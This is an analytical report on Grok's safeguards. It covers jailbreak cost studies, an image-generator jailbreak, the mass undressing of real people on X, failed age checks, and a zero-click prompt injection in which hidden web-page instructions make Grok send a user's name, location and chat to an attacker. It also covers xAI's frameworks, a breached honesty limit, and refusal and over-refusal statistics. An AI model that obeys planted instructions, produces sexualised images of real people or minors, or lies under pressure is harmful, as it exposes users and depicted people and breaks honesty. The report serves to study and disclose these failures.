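The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, but more than three quarters of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area. The average costs are the researchers' spending divided by the number of jailbreaks they found, so a model looks cheaper to break if many of the jailbreaks are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues also calculated what a careful attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. This came to between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in four of the five areas, and between $307 and $581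 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models stayed in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, although the dollar figures changed.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The researchers judged whether an answer was specific, relevant and detailed enough for a specialist to assess, but did not check whether the instructions would work in practice. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, gives much more detail about its method and errors than most of the companies that have tested Grok.

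An easy jailbreak for one model weakens the protection that other models provide, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can take the same request to Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own summary, makes this its main argument for a common minimum standard. The argument is strongest where Grok is about as capable as its rivals, since an attacker gains little from a model that complies but cannot answer correctly.

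The researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, which contradicts another claim in that summary, that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested. Two weeks earlier, they had found ten on Grok 4.3 among the expert's combinations. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. None of the four models in the table had one for biology, which fits the UK institute's experience that companies protect this subject most heavily. xAI has used input filters against both biological and chemical requests since 2025, yet chemistry was the cheapest area in which to find and confirm a jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

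The tests found no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5, but the software that graded the answers may have missed some. When people checked a sample from earlier tests, they found that the software had missed 20 of the 60 successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. The share it misses must vary between attacks, because it found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. The drop from ten to none probably reflects a real improvement.

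## Reports of single flaws in images and web browsing

FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of attacks on Grok 4.5 and counted the ones that worked. Other outsiders have published reports that each describe a single flaw. Someone finds a way past a safeguard, records it, and tells the company and then the public. Such a report shows that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, because the finder usually tries whatever looks promising and stops when something works.

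Even so, a company can fix a flaw that someone has described to it, but it can learn little about what to fix from a score of 43%. Reports of single flaws have also covered parts of Grok that tests of written instructions leave out, such as its image generator and its ability to read web pages.

### A jailbreak for pictures

On June 11, 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells red-teaming, found that a jailbreak for ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok. It published the finding on July 14 in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, and Axios reported it as an exclusive in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. Grok produced pictures of nude women and of bloody body parts, although the researchers had not asked for either. Neither account specifies the version of Grok or whether the researchers used the website, the phone app or X.

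When Axios tried the same prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited pictures, and it gave Axios a video of the jailbreak working the weekend before. xAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

Both results can be right. If the prompt works once in ten tries, a tester who makes ten attempts will see only refusals about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But Axios does not report how many times it tried, nor Mindgard how many attempts it needed. Without those numbers, Mindgard's reply is almost impossible to disprove, because any run of refusals might have been too short. xAI could also have changed the image generator between the two tests. The evidence shows only that around mid-July Grok sometimes refused this prompt and sometimes complied.

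Some of the pictures may also not count as failures, because xAI allows some sexual and violent material and Grok's terms of service warn of it. But the warning Axios quotes concerns dialogue and applies when users choose certain features or write suggestively, so it does not cover gory pictures that nobody requested. Grok's refusals of the prompt in Axios's test also suggest that xAI meant to block at least some of this output.

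Mindgard found Grok's pictures milder than ChatGPT's. Grok's violent images resembled horror films and its sexual ones resembled magazine shoots, whereas ChatGPT produced realistic scenes of torture and sexual abuse. This is one of the few comparisons in which Grok did better than a leading rival, but it rests on the researchers' impressions of pictures they selected. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make fake pictures of real people, and that he suspected more testing would turn up illegal material. Mindgard demonstrated neither, though the first is easy to believe because Grok had made such pictures six months earlier for people who used no jailbreak.

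### Sexualised pictures on request

In December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. They tagged the account under a picture, usually of a woman, and asked it to show the person in a bikini or without clothes. Grok posted the altered picture publicly. Some users had been doing this since the summer.

The research group AI Forensics collected more than 20,000 pictures that the account generated between December 25 and January 1. According to its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The group also reported that 2% of the pictures showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but this figure is less certain because Google's Gemini model judged the ages. If Gemini mistook 1% of adults for minors, those errors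 would account for about half of the 2%.

Estimates of the total vary. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 an hour in early January, but describes these as requests in one place and images in another. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, gives about 3 million images between December 29 and January 9, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. That is about 10,000 images an hour. The two rates may cover different days and use different definitions, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

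Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British watchdog, found criminal sexual imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to have been made with Grok's image tool (*AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says*, 2026). Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making it.

A sexualised picture of a real person harms that person as soon as it is posted, even if they have never used Grok. This harm is more direct than that of weapons instructions, which are of little use without materials and skill. The picture also did not exist before Grok made it, so the usual defence that the information is already available elsewhere does not apply.

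xAI put image generation behind a subscription on January 9 and restricted the X account's editing of real people on January 15. The results depended on the product. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share of the account's pictures showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14, but that Grok's website and app could still make far more explicit ones. Common Sense Media found on January 15 that a free account could still produce revealing fakes fairly easily. It tested on the day of the new restriction, which may not have reached every user yet, but the subscription requirement was already six days old.

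In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such pictures were still on Grok's platform. They may have been made earlier, so the report is weaker evidence of what the generator would make in June.

### Age checks

A company that allows sexual content for adults needs some way to recognise children. Tests of the model's refusals would not reveal a failure to recognise them, because the model may be giving a 14-year-old content that xAI permits for adults.

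xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17. Common Sense Media checked how the company enforced this in the phone app, on the website and through the X account, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17. The website did not ask for the user's age. The app asked at sign-up but accepted any answer, so a teenager who typed an earlier birth date got the full adult version, including companions designed for erotic role-play. Grok also ignored clues in the conversation, such as talk of classes and parents or even a statement that the user was underage.

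Teenagers who gave their true age in the app got a restricted version with a Kids Mode, but it still produced sexualised pictures. In long conversations, the one companion meant for teenagers, a cartoon red panda, began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit content. Cisco's multi-turn attacks also worked by prolonging a conversation, but a lonely teenager might do the same without trying to get past the safeguards.

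Common Sense Media (2026) released the assessment on January 27, when Grok 4.1 was xAI's newest flagship, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". Its main findings are examples, not failure rates, so they do not show how often Kids Mode fails. The finding on age checks does not need a rate, because a website that never asks for a user's age fails to identify any child who visits it.

### A web page that leaked the user's data

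Grok can read web pages for its users, which exposes it to prompt injection. Adversa AI, which had jailbroken Grok 3 the year before, demonstrated such an attack in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 20, 2026). When a user asks Grok's web chat to summarise an ordinary-looking page, instructions hidden in the page cause Grok to send the attacker the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, along with everything the user has typed in that conversation. The user does not click on anything and sees no warning. In the demonstration, the conversation was about the user's health.

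Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the demonstration used Grok 4.5 Fast on grok.com. It therefore presumably ran with xAI's own system prompt. The article also reports that the attack succeeded in about 40% of roughly 20 attempts since June, though reports of single flaws don't usually give a success rate. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The failures came from technical errors in carrying out the attack, not from Grok blocking it. The 40% therefore reflects the attack's reliability more than Grok's resistance, and a more careful attacker might succeed more often.

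Adversa AI had reported the flaw on June 3, five weeks before xAI released Grok 4.5, so it must have first tested an older model. The flaw persisted in the newer model, which supports Adversa AI's argument that the fix belongs in the software around the model. For example, xAI could require the user's approval before Grok contacts an unfamiliar address. xAI's published scores for its models' resistance to prompt injection do not show whether such a control exists.

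Adversa AI also used the technique to get forbidden content from Google's Gemini, but could not steal data with it. The firm's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the Gemini tool involved has no access to outside websites, so it could not send the data anywhere.

The victim of this attack is the person using Grok, who in most tests of its safeguards plays the attacker. The attacker only has to publish a page and wait, so an attack that fails more often than not can still work on someone. Cyber Security News found no reported case of anyone using it against real users. Adversa AI has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells software that it says stops this attack on coding agents. It withheld the working version of the attack, and nobody outside the company appears to have reproduced the leak.

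### What happened after researchers told xAI

These researchers reported their findings before publishing them, so their accounts are also evidence of how xAI treats such reports. In November, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), an article for the Israeli news site ynet, added a case from the security company Profero. Profero found that a single planted instruction could let an attacker take over the server in Grok Bot, a service in which AI agents carry out long tasks on a rented computer.

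| Reported by | Date of report | xAI's reply | Flaw still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI | June 3, 2026 | Acknowledgement with no timetable, then silence after messages on August 4 and 10 | August 19 |
| Mindgard | June 12, 2026 | Automated message | Mid-July |
| Profero | August 24, 2026 | Nothing of substance | More than 75 days later |

It is unclear whether xAI has fixed the data leak since August 19. No public patch existed when Adversa AI published, and neither company appears to have announced one by early December.

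xAI had dismissed a similar report before. In December 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post on a security researcher's blog, showed that an older Grok could leak a user's chat through X's iPhone app, though not through the web version. xAI at first replied that it could not reproduce the leak, which the researcher found quite reliable. It then closed all the issues in the post as "Informational", as quoted by Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. At that time Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Two of those three items were among the data that Adversa AI extracted 20 months later.

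These four cases are not a fair sample of the reports xAI receives. Researchers have a less dramatic story to publish when their report leads to a quick repair. xAI may also have worked on these flaws without telling anyone. Researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish, but Mindgard waited 32 days and Adversa AI waited 78.

Rivals have not always done better. Mindgard was still waiting for a satisfactory fix from OpenAI, which seemed to have blocked the original wording of the image jailbreak but not close variations. Adversa AI never reported the attack on Gemini to Google, whose flaw-reporting programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack still became much less successful over the summer. Adversa AI could not tell whether new filters or a new model was the cause.

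Still, the three reports from 2026 came from separate companies and concerned different products, and none of the companies describes a reply that addressed the flaw itself. xAI issued more than 240 updates while the flaw Profero reported remained open, so a lack of new releases did not prevent a fix.

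## What xAI said and changed after the reports

xAI also said little in public about the red-team tests of 2025. Neither the company nor Musk appears to have replied to the tests by Adversa AI, Holistic AI, SplxAI and NeuralTrust, and xAI's later safety documents do not mention them. But xAI changed its safeguards several times after launching Grok 4, and some of the changes address weaknesses that these testers had found. The tests may not have prompted the changes, since xAI had promised a new safety framework as early as February 2025.

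### The first week

On July 15, 2025, six days after the launch, Eleventh Hour updated *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* to say that xAI had introduced simple filters for chemical, biological and self-harm requests. The filters seemed to work by keyword, and they stopped none of the methods in the post. A keyword filter can miss a request that identifies a weapon by its military code or asks about suicide without naming it, and Eleventh Hour had used both kinds of request.

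On July 16, Eleventh Hour reported a brief conversation with a member of xAI's safety staff, passed on further findings, and saw no additional protections, though only a day had passed. A comment under the post, apparently also by Eleventh Hour, said the dangerous answers were unintentional because xAI meant its classifiers to catch them, but the classifiers worked poorly. If so, xAI regarded these answers as failures rather than as part of an "unfiltered" product.

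xAI did speak publicly about other faults in Grok 4 that month. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, an article for Fortune, quotes a statement about two of them. When a user asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and repeated a meme about its predecessor's antisemitic posts. When a user asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company reported that it had investigated immediately, changed the prompts and published the changes. The quoted statement does not mention weapons, drugs or suicide.

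### The missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and safety researchers at two rival companies objected. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as reported by Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Barak complained that xAI had published nothing about its safety tests and that it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. Even DeepSeek R1, he added, sometimes needed a jailbreak before it would misbehave. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major AI companies.

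Both men worked for competitors, as Barak himself pointed out. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google "have issues" of their own, and both companies had released models before the accompanying cards. He argued that they at least tested their models and documented the findings. As Al-Sibai reports it, his concession covers only Anthropic's rivals, so it was easy to make. But the critics' motives hardly matter to their main point, because anyone could see that xAI had not published a card.

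xAI had also made a promise of its own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other companies in committing to disclose its models' capabilities and the outcomes of its risk assessments. Nolan asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would appear, and xAI did not respond.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied to the critics on X that it was "false" to say xAI had done no dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. His statement could be true and still not answer Barak, because a dangerous-capability test measures what a model knows or can do, usually with its safeguards removed. A company could run one thoroughly without checking whether the model refuses harmful requests.

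Marks also wondered whether xAI's results called for additional safeguards. xAI's later card for Grok 4 indicates that they did, since it gives the model's strong biological and chemical knowledge as the reason for its filters. The card doesn't show whether xAI already had those results on July 9 and launched the model without working filters anyway, or measured the danger too late. It gives no test dates and describes the versions available to customers on August 20.

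xAI has since published its cards sooner. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days after that model's release, and the card for Grok 4.6 carries the release date itself.

### Three measures in the Grok 4 card

xAI attributed two faults to "previous generations" of Grok: a willingness to assist serious crime, and a tendency to obey instructions planted by an attacker. This wording passes over Grok 4's own first weeks, when Eleventh Hour found the first fault in the new model.

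The card describes three measures against misuse. The first is the refusal policy in the system prompt, which particularly emphasizes weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. xAI apparently added these instructions to its consumer prompt only in late August, and published them later. That would help explain the July answers, since Eleventh Hour would have been using an app whose system prompt had no instructions on what to refuse.

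The second measure is a warning about jailbreaks, which xAI reports works well against "common" strategies. A warning should help most against tricks the model can recognise. This fits the aiXamine study a year later, in which Grok 4 resisted fixed jailbreaks much better than adaptive ones.

The third measure is a set of filters that use an AI model to classify requests. These should catch some requests that a keyword list would miss. For biological and chemical weapons, the filters screen for requests for help with what xAI calls critical steps: planning, getting around supply controls, acquiring materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out laboratory methods. xAI identified these steps with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. When a filter activates, the user gets a short message declining to answer.

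The new protections did not work reliably at first. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published about two weeks after the card, Grok 4 still answered a plain request about a chemical weapon in late August. By early September it no longer did, apparently because of both filtering and the model's own refusals. The author expected that an experienced or persistent user could still get past the protections, but did not report testing this.

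xAI continued to work on the filters. It introduced a new one with Grok 4.1 in November 2025, training it partly on attacks that Grok had generated, and for the first time published how often a filter missed restricted questions.

### The safety prefix

The Grok 4 card does not state whether the refusal policy stayed in place when a developer wrote a different system prompt or, as in SplxAI's July test, sent none.

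xAI answered this for its next models. The card for Grok Code Fast 1, dated August 26, 2025, introduced the safety prefix, and Grok 4 Fast brought it to a general-purpose model on September 19. When a developer's program calls Grok 4 Fast, xAI puts its own fixed text at the start of the conversation. The developer's system prompt follows, and then the user's messages. If the developer sends no system prompt, the model still reads the prefix. Developers can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but xAI trains the model to ignore any instruction that conflicts with its policy.

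xAI also found that, with the policy in the prefix, Grok Code Fast 1 needed less safety training and was less likely to invent policies in its reasoning. However, a model trained to consult a policy may behave worse when the policy is missing.

In models that have it, the prefix fixes the specific weakness that SplxAI measured. It is unclear whether xAI ever added the prefix to Grok 4, the model SplxAI tested.

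The prefix lists 12 prohibited activities. The table compares that list and the filters xAI described for Grok 4 Fast with the requests Eleventh Hour made in July.

| Request in July 2025 | On the prefix's list | Among the filtered subjects xAI names |
|---|---|---|
| Two nerve agents | Yes | Yes |
| Plague bacteria | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapon | Yes | No |
| Synthetic opioid | Doubtful | No |
| Extremist propaganda | Not by name | No |
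| Suicide | No | Yes |

It is doubtful whether the filter covers the opioid, because the list includes only drugs in Schedule I, the US category for substances with no accepted medical use, and the opioid is a Schedule II drug used in medicine. Grok 4 Fast may still refuse such requests because of its training, and xAI's list of filtered subjects may be incomplete. But the omission of suicide appears to have mattered in Henrys's test for LBC that autumn, because Grok noted the omission in its reasoning before providing the information, and the filter failed to catch the request.

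Even for a listed activity, the prefix tells the model to refuse only when the user's intent is clear, and an educational excuse like Eleventh Hour's makes that intent less clear. A stricter rule would stop more misuse but also block many legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security.

The larger weakness is that the prefix is still an instruction, and a jailbreak can get the model to disregard it like any other instruction. Training the model to rank the policy above everything else makes this harder but does not rule it out. If xAI was attaching a prefix to Grok 4.1 Fast, it gave little protection against Cisco's multi-turn attacks when reasoning was off.

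Developers who want the model to misbehave can also argue against the policy in their system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model had become better at following system prompts and, as a side effect, more vulnerable to ones that encourage misuse. In the company's automated audit, cooperation with misuse under such prompts rose from 20% for Grok 4.1 to 32% for Grok 4.20. If the policy reliably outranked the developer's text, better instruction-following should have made the model safer, so either the ranking did not hold or xAI ran this test without the prefix.

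The Grok 4.20 card does not mention a prefix and emphasises safety training instead. If it works, safety training is sounder than a prefix because a developer cannot edit what the model has learned. However, xAI's June 2026 framework still lists high-priority system prompts among its safeguards, so the company had not abandoned written instructions.

### The Risk Management Framework

xAI published its Risk Management Framework on the same day as the Grok 4 card. Its clearest commitment on misuse is the limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The framework also promises heightened safeguards for requests that could lead to large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. It concentrates on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Helping one person to commit suicide falls far below that threshold, although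 the framework's basic refusal policy covers some smaller crimes.

xAI allows exceptions for vetted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers. It may also let its models answer dangerous requests when the information is already easy to find, for example through an internet search. This second exception could cover a great deal if, as LBC's expert Milnes thought, most of the relevant knowledge has been available for years. But the framework also warns that an AI model could help an attacker by compiling knowledge quickly, and a model can do that with information that is entirely public.

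xAI reserves the right to release a model that exceeds the limits when the company expects the benefits to outweigh the risks identified through a benchmark.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI does not specify whether the questions used for the 1-in-20 limit include jailbreaks. Even if they do, a low average on a fixed set of questions offers little protection when one jailbreak works on nearly everything, because an attacker can use it every time. The author wanted xAI to red-team its safeguards and plan how to detect and block new attacks. FAR.AI's discovery of cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 supports this objection. xAI had not replied when the author republished the review a week later.

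A second limit in the framework concerned honesty, and xAI exceeded it within a week. The company had committed to release only models that lied less than half the time in a test that pressures them to lie. On August 26 it reported a rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1. Drew called this a violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, an article for The Information. xAI argued that the result did not matter much for a model that few people would use as a general assistant. That may be a reasonable view of the risk, but the framework had no exception for coding models. If xAI can waive this limit after seeing the result, it may also waive the limit on weapons questions.

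xAI did not report a result on the restricted questions in its August and September cards, so outsiders had no quick way to check the weapons limit. The November figures for Grok 4.1's filter allow a partial check. The filter missed fewer than 1 in 20 direct questions but more than 1 in 20 disguised ones, although the model behind it might have refused some of those.

### Later versions of the framework

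California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. On December 30, xAI renamed its document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with the law. xAI kept the 1-in-20 limit and both exceptions, and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also added periodic audits by the employees responsible for each risk and a pre-release review of how well the safeguards work.

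The June 30, 2026 version is longer and in some ways stricter. xAI now commits to release a model only after judging its risks acceptable, and to do a full assessment at least once a year. It has also removed the exception for easily available information. xAI describes testing its defences against hacking requests with both public and unpublished jailbreaks, which is closer to the red-teaming the critic had asked for.

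The new framework also drops the 1-in-20 limit, the honesty limit and the section on third-party review. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures for them. The earlier limits were crude, but an outsider could compare them with a published result and find a breach, as happened with Grok Code Fast 1. It is much harder to show that xAI has broken a promise that depends on its own judgement of whether risks are acceptable.

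In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The index also grades areas like governance and research, so it is not a measure of how well Grok refuses harmful requests.

### Testing before release

xAI has given outside testers more access since Grok 4. The card for that model mentions third-party tests only of its hacking ability. Its first version named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester, but xAI removed the name within two days, leaving the card's date unchanged and the claim about third-party testing in place. For Grok 4.20, by contrast, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version so that they could red-team its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks. The card does not name these evaluators or report what they found, so readers cannot tell whether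 xAI had to fix anything.

On May 5, 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements to test models from xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft before their release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing these models lets the government measure what they could contribute to an attack, but not how well the public versions refuse harmful requests. The announcement does not commit CAISI to publishing its results.

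xAI has recently made stronger claims about its safeguards. In August 2026 xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was the best model tested at refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing ordinary research, in a benchmark from the company LatchBio. It was the only model to score above 50% on both measures, a standard that a model could meet while still failing on nearly half of the hazardous tasks. When Grok 4.7 followed on September 21 with new safeguards, xAI announced records on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, which tests refusals of hacking requests, as reported by Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. The HackerBench record carries less weight, because xAI created that benchmark itself.

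## The refusal rates xAI publishes and why outsiders' figures differ

xAI announced records for Grok 4.7 after a year of model cards that reported very few harmful answers. In xAI's refusal test, Grok 4.1 answered at most 7% of harmful requests. Outsiders have measured much higher rates. Cisco reported in May 2026 that attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast without a system prompt succeeded between 24% and 88% of the time, depending on the reasoning mode and the number of messages.

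### How xAI measures refusals

From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, xAI used the same internal test of several thousand clearly criminal requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A second model graded the replies. The table gives the share of requests that Grok answered, with and without jailbreaks.

| Model and mode | Date of card | System prompt | Plain | Jailbreak in user's message | Jailbreak in system prompt |
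|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | August 20, 2025 | With refusal policy | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4, web | August 20, 2025 | With refusal policy | 0% | 1% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 19, 2025 | Safety prefix | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | September 19, 2025 | Safety prefix | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | November 17, 2025 | xAI's production prompt | 7% | 2% | 2% |
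| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | November 17, 2025 | xAI's production prompt | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 7, 2026 | Not stated | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | April 7, 2026 | Not stated | 0% | 2% | 0% |

xAI rounds these rates to whole percentages, so 0% means fewer than one answer in 200. In a set of 3,000 requests, that could be as many as 14 answers.

While testing Grok 4.1, whose rate jumped to 7%, xAI discovered that it had evaluated the earlier models only on the English requests. The 0% figures for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast therefore do not cover the other five languages, and xAI warns that the old and new results are not directly comparable. If each language has an equal share of the requests and Grok 4.1 refused all the English ones, it must have answered about 8% of the rest. But Grok 4.1 may also have been more willing to help than Grok 4, since it cooperated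 with misuse more often in a later xAI audit that covered both models. The Grok 4.1 card gives no corrected rates for the earlier models.

xAI reports that Grok 4.1 answered a smaller share of requests with a jailbreak than without one, probably because xAI counts only the cases in which a jailbreak gets an answer to a request the model would otherwise have refused. If so, an attacker who tried each request both ways with reasoning on would get answers to about 9% of them (the 7% answered without a jailbreak, plus 2% of the remaining 93%).

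xAI made the test harder for Grok 4.5. The requests now range from open criminal intent to well-hidden intent, and some attacks run over several messages. xAI's card for this model carries the date July 14, 2026. SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.6 card on August 12 and revised it on August 17, correcting the results for hacking and self-harm, among others, without listing the old figures. The table uses the revised card and gives the share of requests on which each model failed, with its production safeguards in place and its reasoning effort set to high.

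| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | Not given | 1.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Sexual material involving children | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Biological weapons | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 2.1% | 2.1% |
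| Risky hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on the self-harm test and on StrongREJECT, a published set of forbidden requests. The card does not give the number of requests in either test. If each model received 300 StrongREJECT requests, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.6 points, slightly more than the observed difference, which could therefore be due to chance. With 1,000 requests per model, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

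The fall from 0.73% to 0.04% on standard jailbreaks may partly reflect a change in the test. In the Grok 4.5 card, 0.73% is the combined result for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The Grok 4.6 card lists the same 0.73% under "standard" jailbreaks and puts long multi-turn attacks in a separate row, with no figure for Grok 4.5. If xAI moved the harder attacks into the new row, the old and new rates for standard jailbreaks cover different attacks.

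The perfect scores on biological and chemical weapons could come from small samples. Grok 4.5's 3.3% failure rate on chemical weapons matches one failure in 30 requests. A model that failed on 9.5% of such requests would still refuse 30 in a row about one time in twenty.

The hacking figures come from HackerBench, xAI's own benchmark. In the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, xAI called Grok's 7.8% rate "harmful compliance", which suggests that Grok had helped with clearly malicious requests. In a later version, xAI explained that the figure also includes borderline requests and dual-use ones, which could help either an attacker or a defender. Rival models complied far more often, from 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But xAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and another company could reasonably decide differently.

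### Harmful tasks carried out with tools

xAI's results are less favourable when the model can act as well as talk. AgentHarm, a public benchmark, gives a model tools and asks it to carry out crimes such as fraud or harassment. xAI's published rates are for the version without jailbreaks. In AgentDojo, the model has a legitimate task, and an attacker uses prompt injection to divert it to another, such as sending out private data. For the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a program writes detailed scenarios that put pressure on the model to misbehave. Lower rates are better throughout, and where a cell has two figures, the first is with reasoning and the second without.

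| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 14% | 8% / 10% | 14% / 4% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | 2% | 0% / 3% | 5% / 1% | 33% |
| Audit: misuse with tools | 16% | Not included | 24% | 18% |
| Audit: misuse in chat | 19% | Not included | 33% | 14% |

On these figures, Grok 4.20 was twice as likely as Grok 4 to carry out a harmful task and about 16 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions. However, the test conditions may have differed. xAI tested Grok 4 with a system prompt that contained the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, and found that these additions made the model safer on both benchmarks. It tested Grok 4.1 with that model's production system prompt. The Grok 4.20 card does not specify a system prompt for either benchmark. If xAI left out the policy and warning, the rates could have risen without any change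 in the model.

The audit allows a fairer comparison because xAI reports results for three models side by side. In scenarios with tools, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 18% of the time and Grok 4 did so 16% of the time, which xAI considers roughly comparable. So at least part of the increase on AgentHarm probably comes from the test conditions, although the two tests use different tasks.

There is no similar check on the AgentDojo result. Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely, which might also make it more likely to follow planted instructions, but that is conjecture. Even if the cause was a missing system prompt, an attack that works a third of the time is a serious problem for a model that reads web pages on a user's behalf. The card does not discuss the figure and repeats, almost word for word, the Grok 4.1 card's conclusion that safety training greatly improves robustness to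 attack.

The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 include neither benchmark, so they do not show whether xAI lowered the rates again. Adversa AI was still able to steal chat data through prompt injection in August 2026, at least from the web version.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A low rate of answering harmful requests is only impressive if the model still answers harmless ones, and xAI also tries to avoid needless refusals. The cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 describe training the model to refuse criminal requests "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI promises not to restrict any legitimate use and says its system prompts steer the model away from refusing benign or hypothetical discussions. Discouraging refusals of hypothetical discussions carries a risk, because calling a dangerous request hypothetical is an obvious way to disguise it.

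xAI publishes little evidence of how often Grok refuses harmless requests. On HackerBench's benign tasks, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 refused 0.0%, but the tasks may be too easy to reveal the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 also refused 0.0% of them. Yet according to the first version of the Grok 4.5 card, it refused every task in another benchmark, which asks a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Defenders do such work too. xAI's tests for biological and chemical weapons also contain benign questions, but the cards report only the share of dangerous ones that Grok refused. It is therefore unclear whether Grok 4.6 reached 100% by refusing more of the harmless ones.

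In biology, xAI now seems willing to accept some needless refusals. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model refused 90.7% of a set of highly sensitive questions, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. It describes these questions as non-malicious but potentially useful for developing a weapon. The refusal policy in the Grok 4 card required clear intent to cause harm, so it would not have required these refusals. The change should make the model harder to misuse with an innocent-sounding excuse, but somewhat less useful to biologists with real reasons to ask.

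### Where the gap comes from

Timing explains part of the difference for Grok 4. Holistic AI, SplxAI and NeuralTrust published their results in July 2025, whereas xAI's card of August 20 describes the model with safeguards added since the launch. Grok 4 also resisted nearly all the fixed jailbreaks in an outside study, aiXamine, in August 2026, which supports this explanation.

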